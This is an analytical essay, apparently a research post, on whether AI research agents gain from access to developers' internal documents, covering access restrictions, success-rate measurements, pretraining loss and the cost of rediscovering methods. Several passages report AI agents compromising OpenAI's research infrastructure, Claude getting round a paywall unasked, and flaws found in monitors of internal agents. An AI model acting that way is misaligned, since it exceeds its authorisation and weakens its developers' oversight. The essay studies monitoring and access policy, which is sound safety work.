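Developers have begun to restrict where their models may run. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provides the isolated environments used in training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. Computation for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work, and OpenAI paused this training for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models to test the new safety and security measures.

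On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra, because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Astra had to run in research environments with higher security. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. A 17.2 per cent rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall.

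These percentages reveal how the chips were divided. If Astra-class models had A chips before the change and the others had B, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes B about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models' share of these workloads therefore fell from about 25 per cent to about 11 per cent, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers had found other uses for the chips.

The figures show that a company's most capable model can be the one it restricts most, though they cover reinforcement learning and not how many internal documents an agent could open. If the same rule applies to agents that assist researchers, someone working in an ordinary environment would have to use a weaker model, even though the stronger one would make better use of the same files.

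### More access, more risk

Wider access lets an agent combine what different teams know, but it also increases what the agent could leak. Suppose a company has ten equally valuable projects, each behind its own barrier. An agent with access to k of them can compare k(k − 1)/2 pairs of projects, and anyone who takes control of it can get k tenths of the secrets. With access to five projects, it can compare only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, yet half the secrets are exposed. It needs access to all ten to compare every pair. Most comparisons will turn up nothing useful, but if the benefit comes mainly from combining projects, a company might do better to give a few closely watched agents very wide access than to give every agent access to half the projects.

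Leaks and damage also come from different permissions. An agent that can read files but not change them or run programs can do little direct damage, and without a connection to the outside world it would find it harder to leak what it reads. But it also could not run experiments, so it could not learn by practice what the files leave out. An agent that can launch training jobs can learn this way, but it can also waste chip time, corrupt results or interfere with other people's work.

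How much of this a company will risk depends on how well it can monitor its agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes while it works, but Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Unless other methods improve, developers may have to narrow their agents' access just as the agents become able to use more of it.

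## Do agents with inside access do better research?

A developer that narrows its agents' access presumably gives up some research, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. OpenAI's in-house agents, many of which work with internal code, logs and messages, finish far more research tasks without help than they did in March 2026. Over the same months, OpenAI also gave them better models and much more computation. No developer has reported an experiment that isolates the effect of inside access by changing only which internal material the agents can read.

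### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published reports in September and November 2026 on how agents affect its research. In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses that term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Some of the September evidence is indirect. The decline in support-channel posts and office-hours attendance is a good sign that agents use internal knowledge, because public text can't explain why an experiment failed on OpenAI's own machines. But an agent may often find the cause from the code and the error message, without opening internal documents. Posts and attendance may also have fallen because the infrastructure became more reliable. The decline also doesn't show whether the agents' answers were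 right.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing capacity had grown significantly too. A researcher with twice as many chips would probably run more experiments even without help from agents.

The November report has more direct evidence, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents finished a task without human intervention. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

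The estimated success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. For 1 August to 18 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the inference and serving code that runs a finished model. The high figure is a little surprising because monitoring seems to rely partly on tacit knowledge, but noticing that a run is in trouble is much easier than fixing it, and an agent's attention doesn't lapse from boredom. Agents presumably have inside access for both kinds of work, so access alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 54 percentage points.

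People still give the agents a lot of help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. OpenAI does not break these interventions down by type. When a researcher interrupts an agent to say that a dataset is faulty, the agent may have missed a colleague's Slack message saying so, or nobody may have written it down, in which case inside access would not have helped. OpenAI could sort a few hundred interventions this way to learn how much of the missing knowledge its agents could have read.

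### How OpenAI judged success

Thousands of sessions were too many to check by hand, so for the September report OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts past sessions. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. It also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. For the November comparison it used an updated method.

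Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier to evaluate. A bug fix either passes its tests or doesn't, but nobody may ever find out whether an agent's explanation of a strange result was correct. A classifier that uses a model similar to the agent's may also miss the same mistakes the agent does.

OpenAI warned about another problem, which is that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures for monitoring and serving show how much this could matter. Suppose researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, and that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other all year. If monitoring made up 10 per cent of the tasks in March and 40 per cent in October, the overall success rate would go from

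0.10 × 79 + 0.90 × 25 = 30.4 per cent

to

0.40 × 79 + 0.60 × 25 = 46.6 per cent

without any improvement in the agents. The shares are invented, but OpenAI did find that monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably between January and August.

The reported improvement could also be too low, because people who trust agents more will give them harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers behaved similarly, the tasks within each time band may have become harder too.

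The agents very likely improved at least somewhat, since success at least doubled in both bands while new models also did better on fixed tests. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI could measure it by keeping a set of old tasks and giving them to every new model.

### What researchers say about the agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about how much they valued frontier coding agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computation, to keep them. The question was hypothetical and covered the model, tools and internal documents together. Asking how much staff would give up to keep the agents' access to Slack and old experiment records would have measured the value of inside access more directly.

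According to The Rundown AI's summary of the interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's reported contribution is the best evidence so far that in-house agents contribute ideas as well as labour. These insights probably drew on OpenAI's own runs, which outsiders can't see, though a good enough model might have had the same ideas from public papers.

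Anthropic has a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they involve, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. An agent can lead a task and still do it badly, so this measure is better evidence of how much work the company delegates than of how good the work is.

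### METR's studies of developers

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval about 2 to 40 per cent). Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

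The tools in that trial are long out of date, and so is the slowdown it measured, but METR's explanation is still relevant. One of several likely causes was that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. The projects were public and the AI tools could read every file, but this knowledge was in the developers' heads or scattered through years of discussion. Permission to read the code does not supply it, whether in an open-source project or at OpenAI.

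METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) later concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. Some participants held back work they expected AI to speed up. In a progress report, METR (2026) adds that many developers had begun running agents on several tasks at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

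Developers can greatly shrink the measured benefit of AI by keeping tasks out of a study. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 20 per cent. If she keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the study, AI helps with only 10 of the remaining 70, and the measured saving is about 7 per cent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated small speed-ups from AI of 6 per cent across the sample and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. For the developer who seemed to gain the most, the speed-up was 25 per cent. These figures are probably too low, given who stayed out of the study.

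METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the main difficulty because nobody has to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task and compared models, but the same design would work for comparing two levels of access to documents with one model.

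The effect of internal documents might be easier to find in tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A useful evaluation has to fill a gap in what the staff already have, and often has to avoid something they tried and dropped. METR's old notes and discussions might therefore help an agent more with this task than with the script, or they might make no difference if the models have poor judgement about evaluations.

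### Tests built from private material

OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test described in OpenAI's system cards, comes close to the work of an in-house agent. It consists of 20 research and engineering problems that the company ran into, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. They include unexplained drops in performance, odd measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model receives the relevant code and the records of the run, and has to explain what went wrong. The invented run in which a penalty's strength had defaulted to zero would make a typical question.

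In 2025 OpenAI's models solved hardly any of these problems. They had the evidence but could not interpret it, so inside access was not enough for the models of that time. These results are too old to indicate how GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

The test does not measure the value of the records, because OpenAI never tested how much worse the models would do without them. A version for today's agents would also need more care, because OpenAI's staff solved all of these problems and somebody probably wrote up the solutions. An agent with permission to search the company's messages might find the explanation there and score full marks without diagnosing anything. That would invalidate the test, although finding past solutions would be a real benefit of inside access in daily work.

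Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* compares public with private code on a larger scale. Of its 1,865 programming tasks from 41 codebases, 731 are public and 276 come from the commercial code of 18 startups. Scale AI keeps the other 858 back to check later whether models have become too closely tuned to the public ones. Each task comes from two consecutive versions of a codebase where the change fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent gets the earlier version and has to write a change that passes tests for the new behaviour and breaks nothing else.

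When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the best models did worse on the commercial tasks, which use startups' private code, than on the public ones. GPT-5's score fell by about a third, from 23.1 per cent on the public tasks to 14.9 per cent on the commercial ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell by about a fifth, from 22.7 to 17.8 per cent. The agents could read the whole codebase in both parts, so a lack of access did not cause the drop. The models may have known the public projects from training, although Scale AI chose ones whose licences should discourage developers from training on them. The startups' code may also be harder.

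Newer models have made that comparison outdated. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even a current comparison would cover only part of what an in-house agent can use, because the tasks include code and tests but not the chat threads or failed experiments behind them.

Real work inside companies looks much harder than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length, measured in human working time, at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam finds that an estimate from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the figure for the same models at work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. For the best models of early September, he puts the benchmark-based figure at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about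 12 minutes).

OpenAI's agents did far worse on real tasks than on benchmarks, even with inside access. A benchmark task comes with everything needed to solve it, while a real one may depend on a file that the agent never finds. Inside access may still reduce the gap in performance, but nobody knows how much worse the agents would do without it.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, as when a researcher may ask an agent to get a bad idea to work. If 15 per cent of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent that succeeded at 80 per cent of all its tasks would be completing 94 per cent (0.80/0.85) of the possible ones. That is a much stricter standard than 80 per cent on a benchmark, so at least part of the gap comes from applying different standards.

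### Why the evidence does not isolate inside access

Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers moved to newer models and used them far more, and the software around the models also changed. At list prices, the median researcher's use rose from over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. Some of that increase may reflect more expensive models, but an agent with a larger budget can try more approaches and check its work more often.

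The documents probably changed too. By August many employees had connected ChatGPT to Slack, and agents leave behind code, notes and logs that later agents can read. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate, and OpenAI reports only their combined effect.

Comparing insiders with outsiders does not answer the question either. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that insiders also have early access to new models and large budgets for running them. If OpenAI's researchers got more out of agents than a university group did, either advantage could be the reason. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was not a controlled experiment, has the same problem.

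The closest thing to a proper test is Google's blind trial of its customised Gemini, which varied the internal training but kept the company, tools and period the same. It is good evidence that internal knowledge can make an agent more useful to programmers. But it tested the effect of training on documents, not searching them, and only for everyday software engineering. A research agent faces more questions that nobody in the company can answer yet.

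OpenAI might be able to make an easier comparison using its permission rules. Its data agent has the same permissions as the person using it. If its research agents work the same way, an agent's access widens when its user gets clearance for another project, while the model stays the same. OpenAI could compare the agent's success before and after. But people usually get clearance because their work is about to change, so the agent's tasks would change at the same time.

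### The missing experiment

A developer could run the decisive experiment with what it already has. It would have one model attempt every task in a fixed set both with and without internal documents. Half the tasks would come from capabilities research and half from safety research. Comparing the four groups of attempts would show how much the documents help and whether they help both kinds of research equally.

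The tasks should be real tasks that staff have already finished, so that graders know what a good result looks like. A capabilities task might be to find out why a training run slowed down. A safety task might be to build a monitor that catches planted misbehaviour, with the monitor scored on examples the agent has never seen. Many safety questions can't be scored this way, so the result would apply only to the measurable part of safety research.

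For each task, the developer would copy its internal records as they stood on the day the staff began work, so that the agents could not look up the answer. All the agents would get the code needed to attempt the task and the same public papers. Only the group with access could also search the internal documents, messages and experiment records. Every agent would have the same budget of tokens and chip time, so one that spent an hour reading old messages would have less left for experiments, as in real work. The model must not have been trained on the internal documents, or the group without access would have some of that information anyway. Graders should not know which group an attempt came from.

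Suppose that the success rates came out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Without internal documents | With internal documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tasks | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| Safety tasks | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

The difference between the gains is

(50 − 35) − (40 − 35) = 10 points

and this is the figure that shows whether inside access favours capabilities research. It needs a large sample, because chance affects all four success rates. If the attempts were independent, about 170 in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15-point gain on capabilities tasks. Detecting the 10-point difference between the gains with the same reliability would take about 740 attempts in each of the four groups, or nearly 3,000 in all. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so the developer would need hundreds of different tasks. Giving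 the same tasks to agents with and without access would bring the number down somewhat.

OpenAI has the resources to do this. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. If each attempt took one agent workday, 3,000 attempts would use about as much agent time as 530 researchers do in a day. The agents would not refuse to take part, as METR's developers did. Their own experiments would need additional chip time, and preparing the tasks and the dated copies of the records would probably take more staff time than anything else.

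Publishing the result would also reveal little, since the company could report that internal documents raised success by 15 points without disclosing what any of them contain. An outside evaluator could check the tasks and the grading on the company's premises, as METR did with other evidence at Anthropic.

### What each result would mean

If the documents made no difference to either kind of task, the agents could presumably get what they needed from the code and their general knowledge. A company could then close most of its records to agents with little harm to its research. But it should first check whether the agents had searched poorly. A person could choose the most relevant documents for some of the tasks, put them directly into the agents' context, and run those tasks again. If the agents then succeeded more often, the records were valuable and the agents had failed to find them.

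Equal gains would mean that inside access speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, at least where both can be measured. Outside safety researchers would then be at a disadvantage even with the same model and budget, which would strengthen the case for giving some of them supervised access to internal records.

A larger gain for capabilities would be more worrying, because giving agents more access would then speed up capabilities research more than safety research. The remedy would depend on the cause. The company may have fewer useful records about safety, its agents may be worse at using those records, or safety tasks may depend less on past records. The test with hand-picked documents would also help identify the cause. If a person could find nothing relevant for most of the safety tasks, the company would need to write more down, and better search would not help.

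If inside access helped more with safety tasks than with other tasks, a developer could open its records to agents on safety projects and restrict access for the others, getting much of the benefit with less risk of leaks. A larger gain on safety tasks would be surprising but not absurd, because an agent looking for signs of misbehaviour in a model may need to know how the company trained it, and that information isn't in any public document.

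Outdated documents could mislead the agents and even lower their success rate. The developer could test this by removing those documents and running the same tasks again. If the success rate recovered, the developer would do better to correct its documents than to restrict access to them.

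## Could an agent work out unpublished methods by itself?

Internal documents would make no difference in the proposed experiment if agents could work out the contents themselves. An agent can guess a method from general knowledge, as experienced engineers often do, or it can try many methods and keep those that work. Its guesses are probably improving, since OpenAI's newest models predict the company's private code much better than their predecessors did. Trial and error works well when a test takes minutes on a few chips, but it becomes extremely expensive when a method makes a difference only in very large runs.

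### How to calculate pretraining loss

The main evidence about guessing is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the one that came second, and so on. The loss over N tokens is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

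A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Suppose that a model gave 0.1 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.2 to "chocolate". Its loss on those three tokens is

−(ln 0.1 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 3 = (2.30 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 1.5

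OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, here about 4.6, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

### OpenAI's curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Base models are models fresh from pretraining. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. He accepted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

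GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability a model gives the correct token (the geometric mean) is 37 per cent at a loss of 0.99 and 47 per cent at 0.76.

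Most of the fall in pretraining loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two joined straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

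Some of this shape could come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the acceleration is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are normally harder to predict, so the change might have hidden some progress after GPT-4. It could not explain a sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

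### How predictable has private code become?

If the figures are right, OpenAI's models can predict a lot of code they weren't trained on. This is not surprising, because most code follows conventions. A programmer who sees the start of a loop or the name of a common function in anyone's code can usually guess what comes next.

But the curve does not show that the models worked anything out from public knowledge alone. OpenAI held out the test code but could still have trained its recent models on other code from the same codebase. That training would expose a model to the house style and the names of internal functions, which would improve its predictions of the test files. Staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* treated the codebase as unseen text when they tested that model, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI has trained later models on it.

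The test set also stays the same while public knowledge grows. If the code contains a method that was secret in 2023 but was published by DeepSeek in 2025, a model trained in 2026 could predict it from DeepSeek's paper. The loss would fall even though the model had only read about the method.

Ord also objects that recent models have had more training on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, using only text newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his conclusions about capability hardly depended on which kind he used. OpenAI's models may differ.

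An average over many tokens also hides what happens to the few that matter most. Imagine a file of 1,000 tokens in which 990 are routine and ten contain an unpublished method. An old model has a loss of 0.95 on the routine tokens and 5 on the other ten. A new model has a loss of 0.72 on the routine tokens but does no better on the method:

old model: (990 × 0.95 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.99

new model: (990 × 0.72 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.76

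The invented file reproduces OpenAI's whole improvement even though the new model has learned no more about the method than the old one had. Conversely, if the old model had learned the method perfectly and nothing else, its loss would have fallen only to 0.94. OpenAI could check for both problems by asking engineers to mark the valuable lines and reporting the loss on those lines separately.

Prediction is also easier than invention, because the model sees the true code up to each point. When it predicts the strength of a penalty, for example, the preceding code already shows that there is one, whereas an agent that starts with an empty file has to think of using a penalty in the first place.

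A low probability matters less if the agent can test its guesses. A loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7 per cent, so an agent that samples guesses at random would need about 148 attempts, on average, to hit the right token. If it can test each of the ten tokens separately, it would need about 1,480 tests in total, which is feasible when each takes a minute. If the method works only when all ten are right, it would need 148¹⁰, or roughly 5 × 10²¹, tests.

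### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, on which loss also falls over time. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), explains that each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. An Anthropic model with a lower loss than an OpenAI model may simply have had an easier test.

Kaplan has a further objection that matters more here. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it leaves out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models differ even more:

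| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the three models at predicting OpenAI's code, but o3 was the most capable. Rediscovering a method requires planning experiments and interpreting their results, and reinforcement learning improves those skills, so models may have become better at rediscovery even during the years when their loss hardly changed. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models supports this. Their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall.

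Developers can also change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. They expect subtler tricks of this kind if regulators or companies adopt limits on loss. They also warn that under such limits, developers would accumulate methods they had discovered but could not use, and that other companies might steal those methods.

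### Rediscovery by experiment

AI has solved famous problems in mathematics without access to anyone's private files, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of similar advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. An agent that can invent new methods should also be able to rediscover unpublished ones. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas the only way to find out whether a training method works is to train a model with it.

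Where training is cheap, agents already do well. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, as fast as possible on eight chips. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a version of the contest that concentrates on the optimizer and counts training steps. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed

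(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7 per cent

of the gap. It ran 811 experiments over 8.7 days, and half of its improvement came in the first 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments and closed only 35.9 per cent, so the choice of experiments mattered more than their number. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

These results are weaker evidence of rediscovery than they look. The code for speedrun records is public, and many of the techniques behind them have appeared in papers. A model's training data may have included a trick, in which case the model only had to recall and adapt it. That is useful, but it would not help with a trick that nobody had published.

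A less obvious idea can bring a large gain. Since January 2025, contestants had cut the record time from 214.2 to 39.9 seconds, mostly through improvements of less than 3 per cent each. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds with a single idea, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). He noticed that the computer's ordinary processors were mostly idle and used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much to rely on them.

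Counting which words follow which is a very old technique, so the new part was seeing that it could be used in the contest. Models trained before that October cannot have read Brunborg's account, so giving several of them the 39.9-second program without internet access would be a fairer test of whether agents can find such ideas.

His method also shows how a model can reach a low loss by looking things up. On some passages, including excerpts from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the record-breaking model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Near-copies of OpenAI's test code in its training data could lower the loss in a similar way, though perhaps by less.

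*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes, on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, that an agent could not work out unpublished methods by itself. Human researchers outside the largest companies can make substantial progress, though. The small company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, for about $0.5 million. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is more than two years of progress. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model's design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data, whose effects multiplied. It has not published the recipe, so nobody outside can tell whether it rediscovered what OpenAI and Anthropic already knew or found something else. Either way, a company without a huge cluster can get a large part of the benefit that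 secrecy is supposed to protect.

Data may be the best subject for automated rediscovery. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the published recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by training on different selections of data and comparing the results.

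Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting training text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. Tests on small models cannot measure that benefit, because the small runs would have worked without the better designs.

### The cost of testing at scale

Magic used speedruns to screen ideas and found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones. Its first attempts at larger runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". An agent restricted to small models would adopt some changes that don't help large models and miss the ones that help only at scale.

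The compute required rises quickly as tests get larger. OpenRSI, a research community that is building tests for AI research agents, lists 18,432 chip-hours for each run of a task based on Marin's models of 0.55 to 2.5 billion weights. That equals the chip time of about 200,000 speedruns of 39.9 seconds, and the models are still tiny compared with those of frontier developers.

Suppose a full-size training run costs $500 million, and a method's effect appears only in runs that use at least a tenth as much compute. Each test costs $50 million, so ten tests cost as much as the full run. Now suppose 40 ideas look equally promising and only one works. An agent that tries them in random order will need 20.5 tests on average.

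| Smallest run that reveals the effect | Cost of one test | Average cost of finding the right idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of the full computation | $50,000 | $1 million |
| 1/100 | $5 million | $103 million |
| 1/10 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Full size | $500 million | $10 billion |

The table gives fractions of the computation. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes a hundredth of the computation, so an effect that appears in such a model belongs in the second row.

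Good judgement reduces the cost. If an agent always placed the right idea among its first five, it would need three tests on average, which would cost $150 million in the third row. It could also test several ideas in one run. Patel and Han found that the gains from data and from model design mostly added up independently, which suggests that researchers can often combine changes safely. But if a combined run fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure.

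Extrapolating from small models helps with gradual effects, as when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, but not with a fault that no small model shows, such as an instability that appears late in a large run. A developer's own agents can test a remedy by resuming from a checkpoint shortly before the fault appears, which might mean repeating 2 per cent of the run. An outsider has no checkpoint and would first have to do all the training that led up to it.

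If the company has already tried the 40 ideas and kept the results, the in-house agent can look up which one worked and may not need to test anything.

### Which methods can agents rediscover?

An agent with a modest budget can probably rediscover most methods whose effects show up within hours in small models. These include many optimizer settings, filters for training data, and faster programs for a single chip. Keeping these methods secret gives a developer a short lead at best, and its own agents would lose little if they could not read the developer's notes on them. The agents might even do better to run a new test than to trust an old result.

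Methods for large-scale reinforcement learning are harder to classify. After OpenAI released o1, every competitor knew that the approach worked. A capable agent could now write many of the practice tasks and the software that scores them, but finding out which mixture of tasks produces a better model still requires long runs on many chips.

An agent without a frontier developer's computing power cannot find effects that appear only near full scale, however clever it is. Better models will make fewer wrong guesses and so need less computation, but the companies with the most chips will benefit from that too. Their agents can investigate new questions with the computation that an outsider's agents would have to use to repeat old tests.

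An agent can't recover the history of a particular model through experiments. It might reinvent an equally good recipe and still not know which documents the company trained the model on, which rewards it used, or what the team changed halfway through training. These details are very important for explaining why the existing model misbehaves, though they hardly matter for building a better one.

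## Is internal knowledge about safety as rich as that about capabilities?

Developers almost certainly hold less unpublished knowledge about safety than about capabilities. They use far less computation for safety research and appear to publish a larger share of its findings. Some of the private safety knowledge is still very valuable, such as the training history of a particular model. How much an agent gains from inside access also depends on how much is already public, so the gain could be smaller or larger for safety than for capabilities.

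### What safety teams know

Some internal safety knowledge is ordinary unpublished research. A team might compare three ways of training a model to admit its mistakes, choose one, and leave a short memo and a folder of results. An agent could read these as easily as the results of an unpublished learning-rate test.

Developers also have private evaluation sets, which are questions and simulated situations that test how a model behaves. There is good reason to keep these private, because a model that has seen a test in its training data may pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the company's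 models.

Incident records cover what models do in real work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. A system that checks the agents' actions before they are carried out blocked about 0.002 per cent, or more than 20,000 in a month. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Anthropic therefore has many records of possible near misses, but its staff have read very few of them. Outsiders hear of only a few incidents. Bot Mutiny mentions one in which Claude, during an internal statistics project, got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to.

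Other records describe training that failed to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a team trains a model to stop flattering users. The flattery disappears from the team's tests but continues in long conversations, which the tests don't cover. No loss curve shows this failure, so the company will record the training as a success until somebody checks long conversations.

The last kind is the engineering of production safeguards, the software that screens requests for misuse or watches what agents do. Public papers explain the general idea, but the company knows how much each check slows the service, how often it blocks something harmless, and what engineers changed after somebody got past it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has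 fixed those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. A full list of such faults and repairs would help people build monitors, but also help people evade them.

### What insiders say

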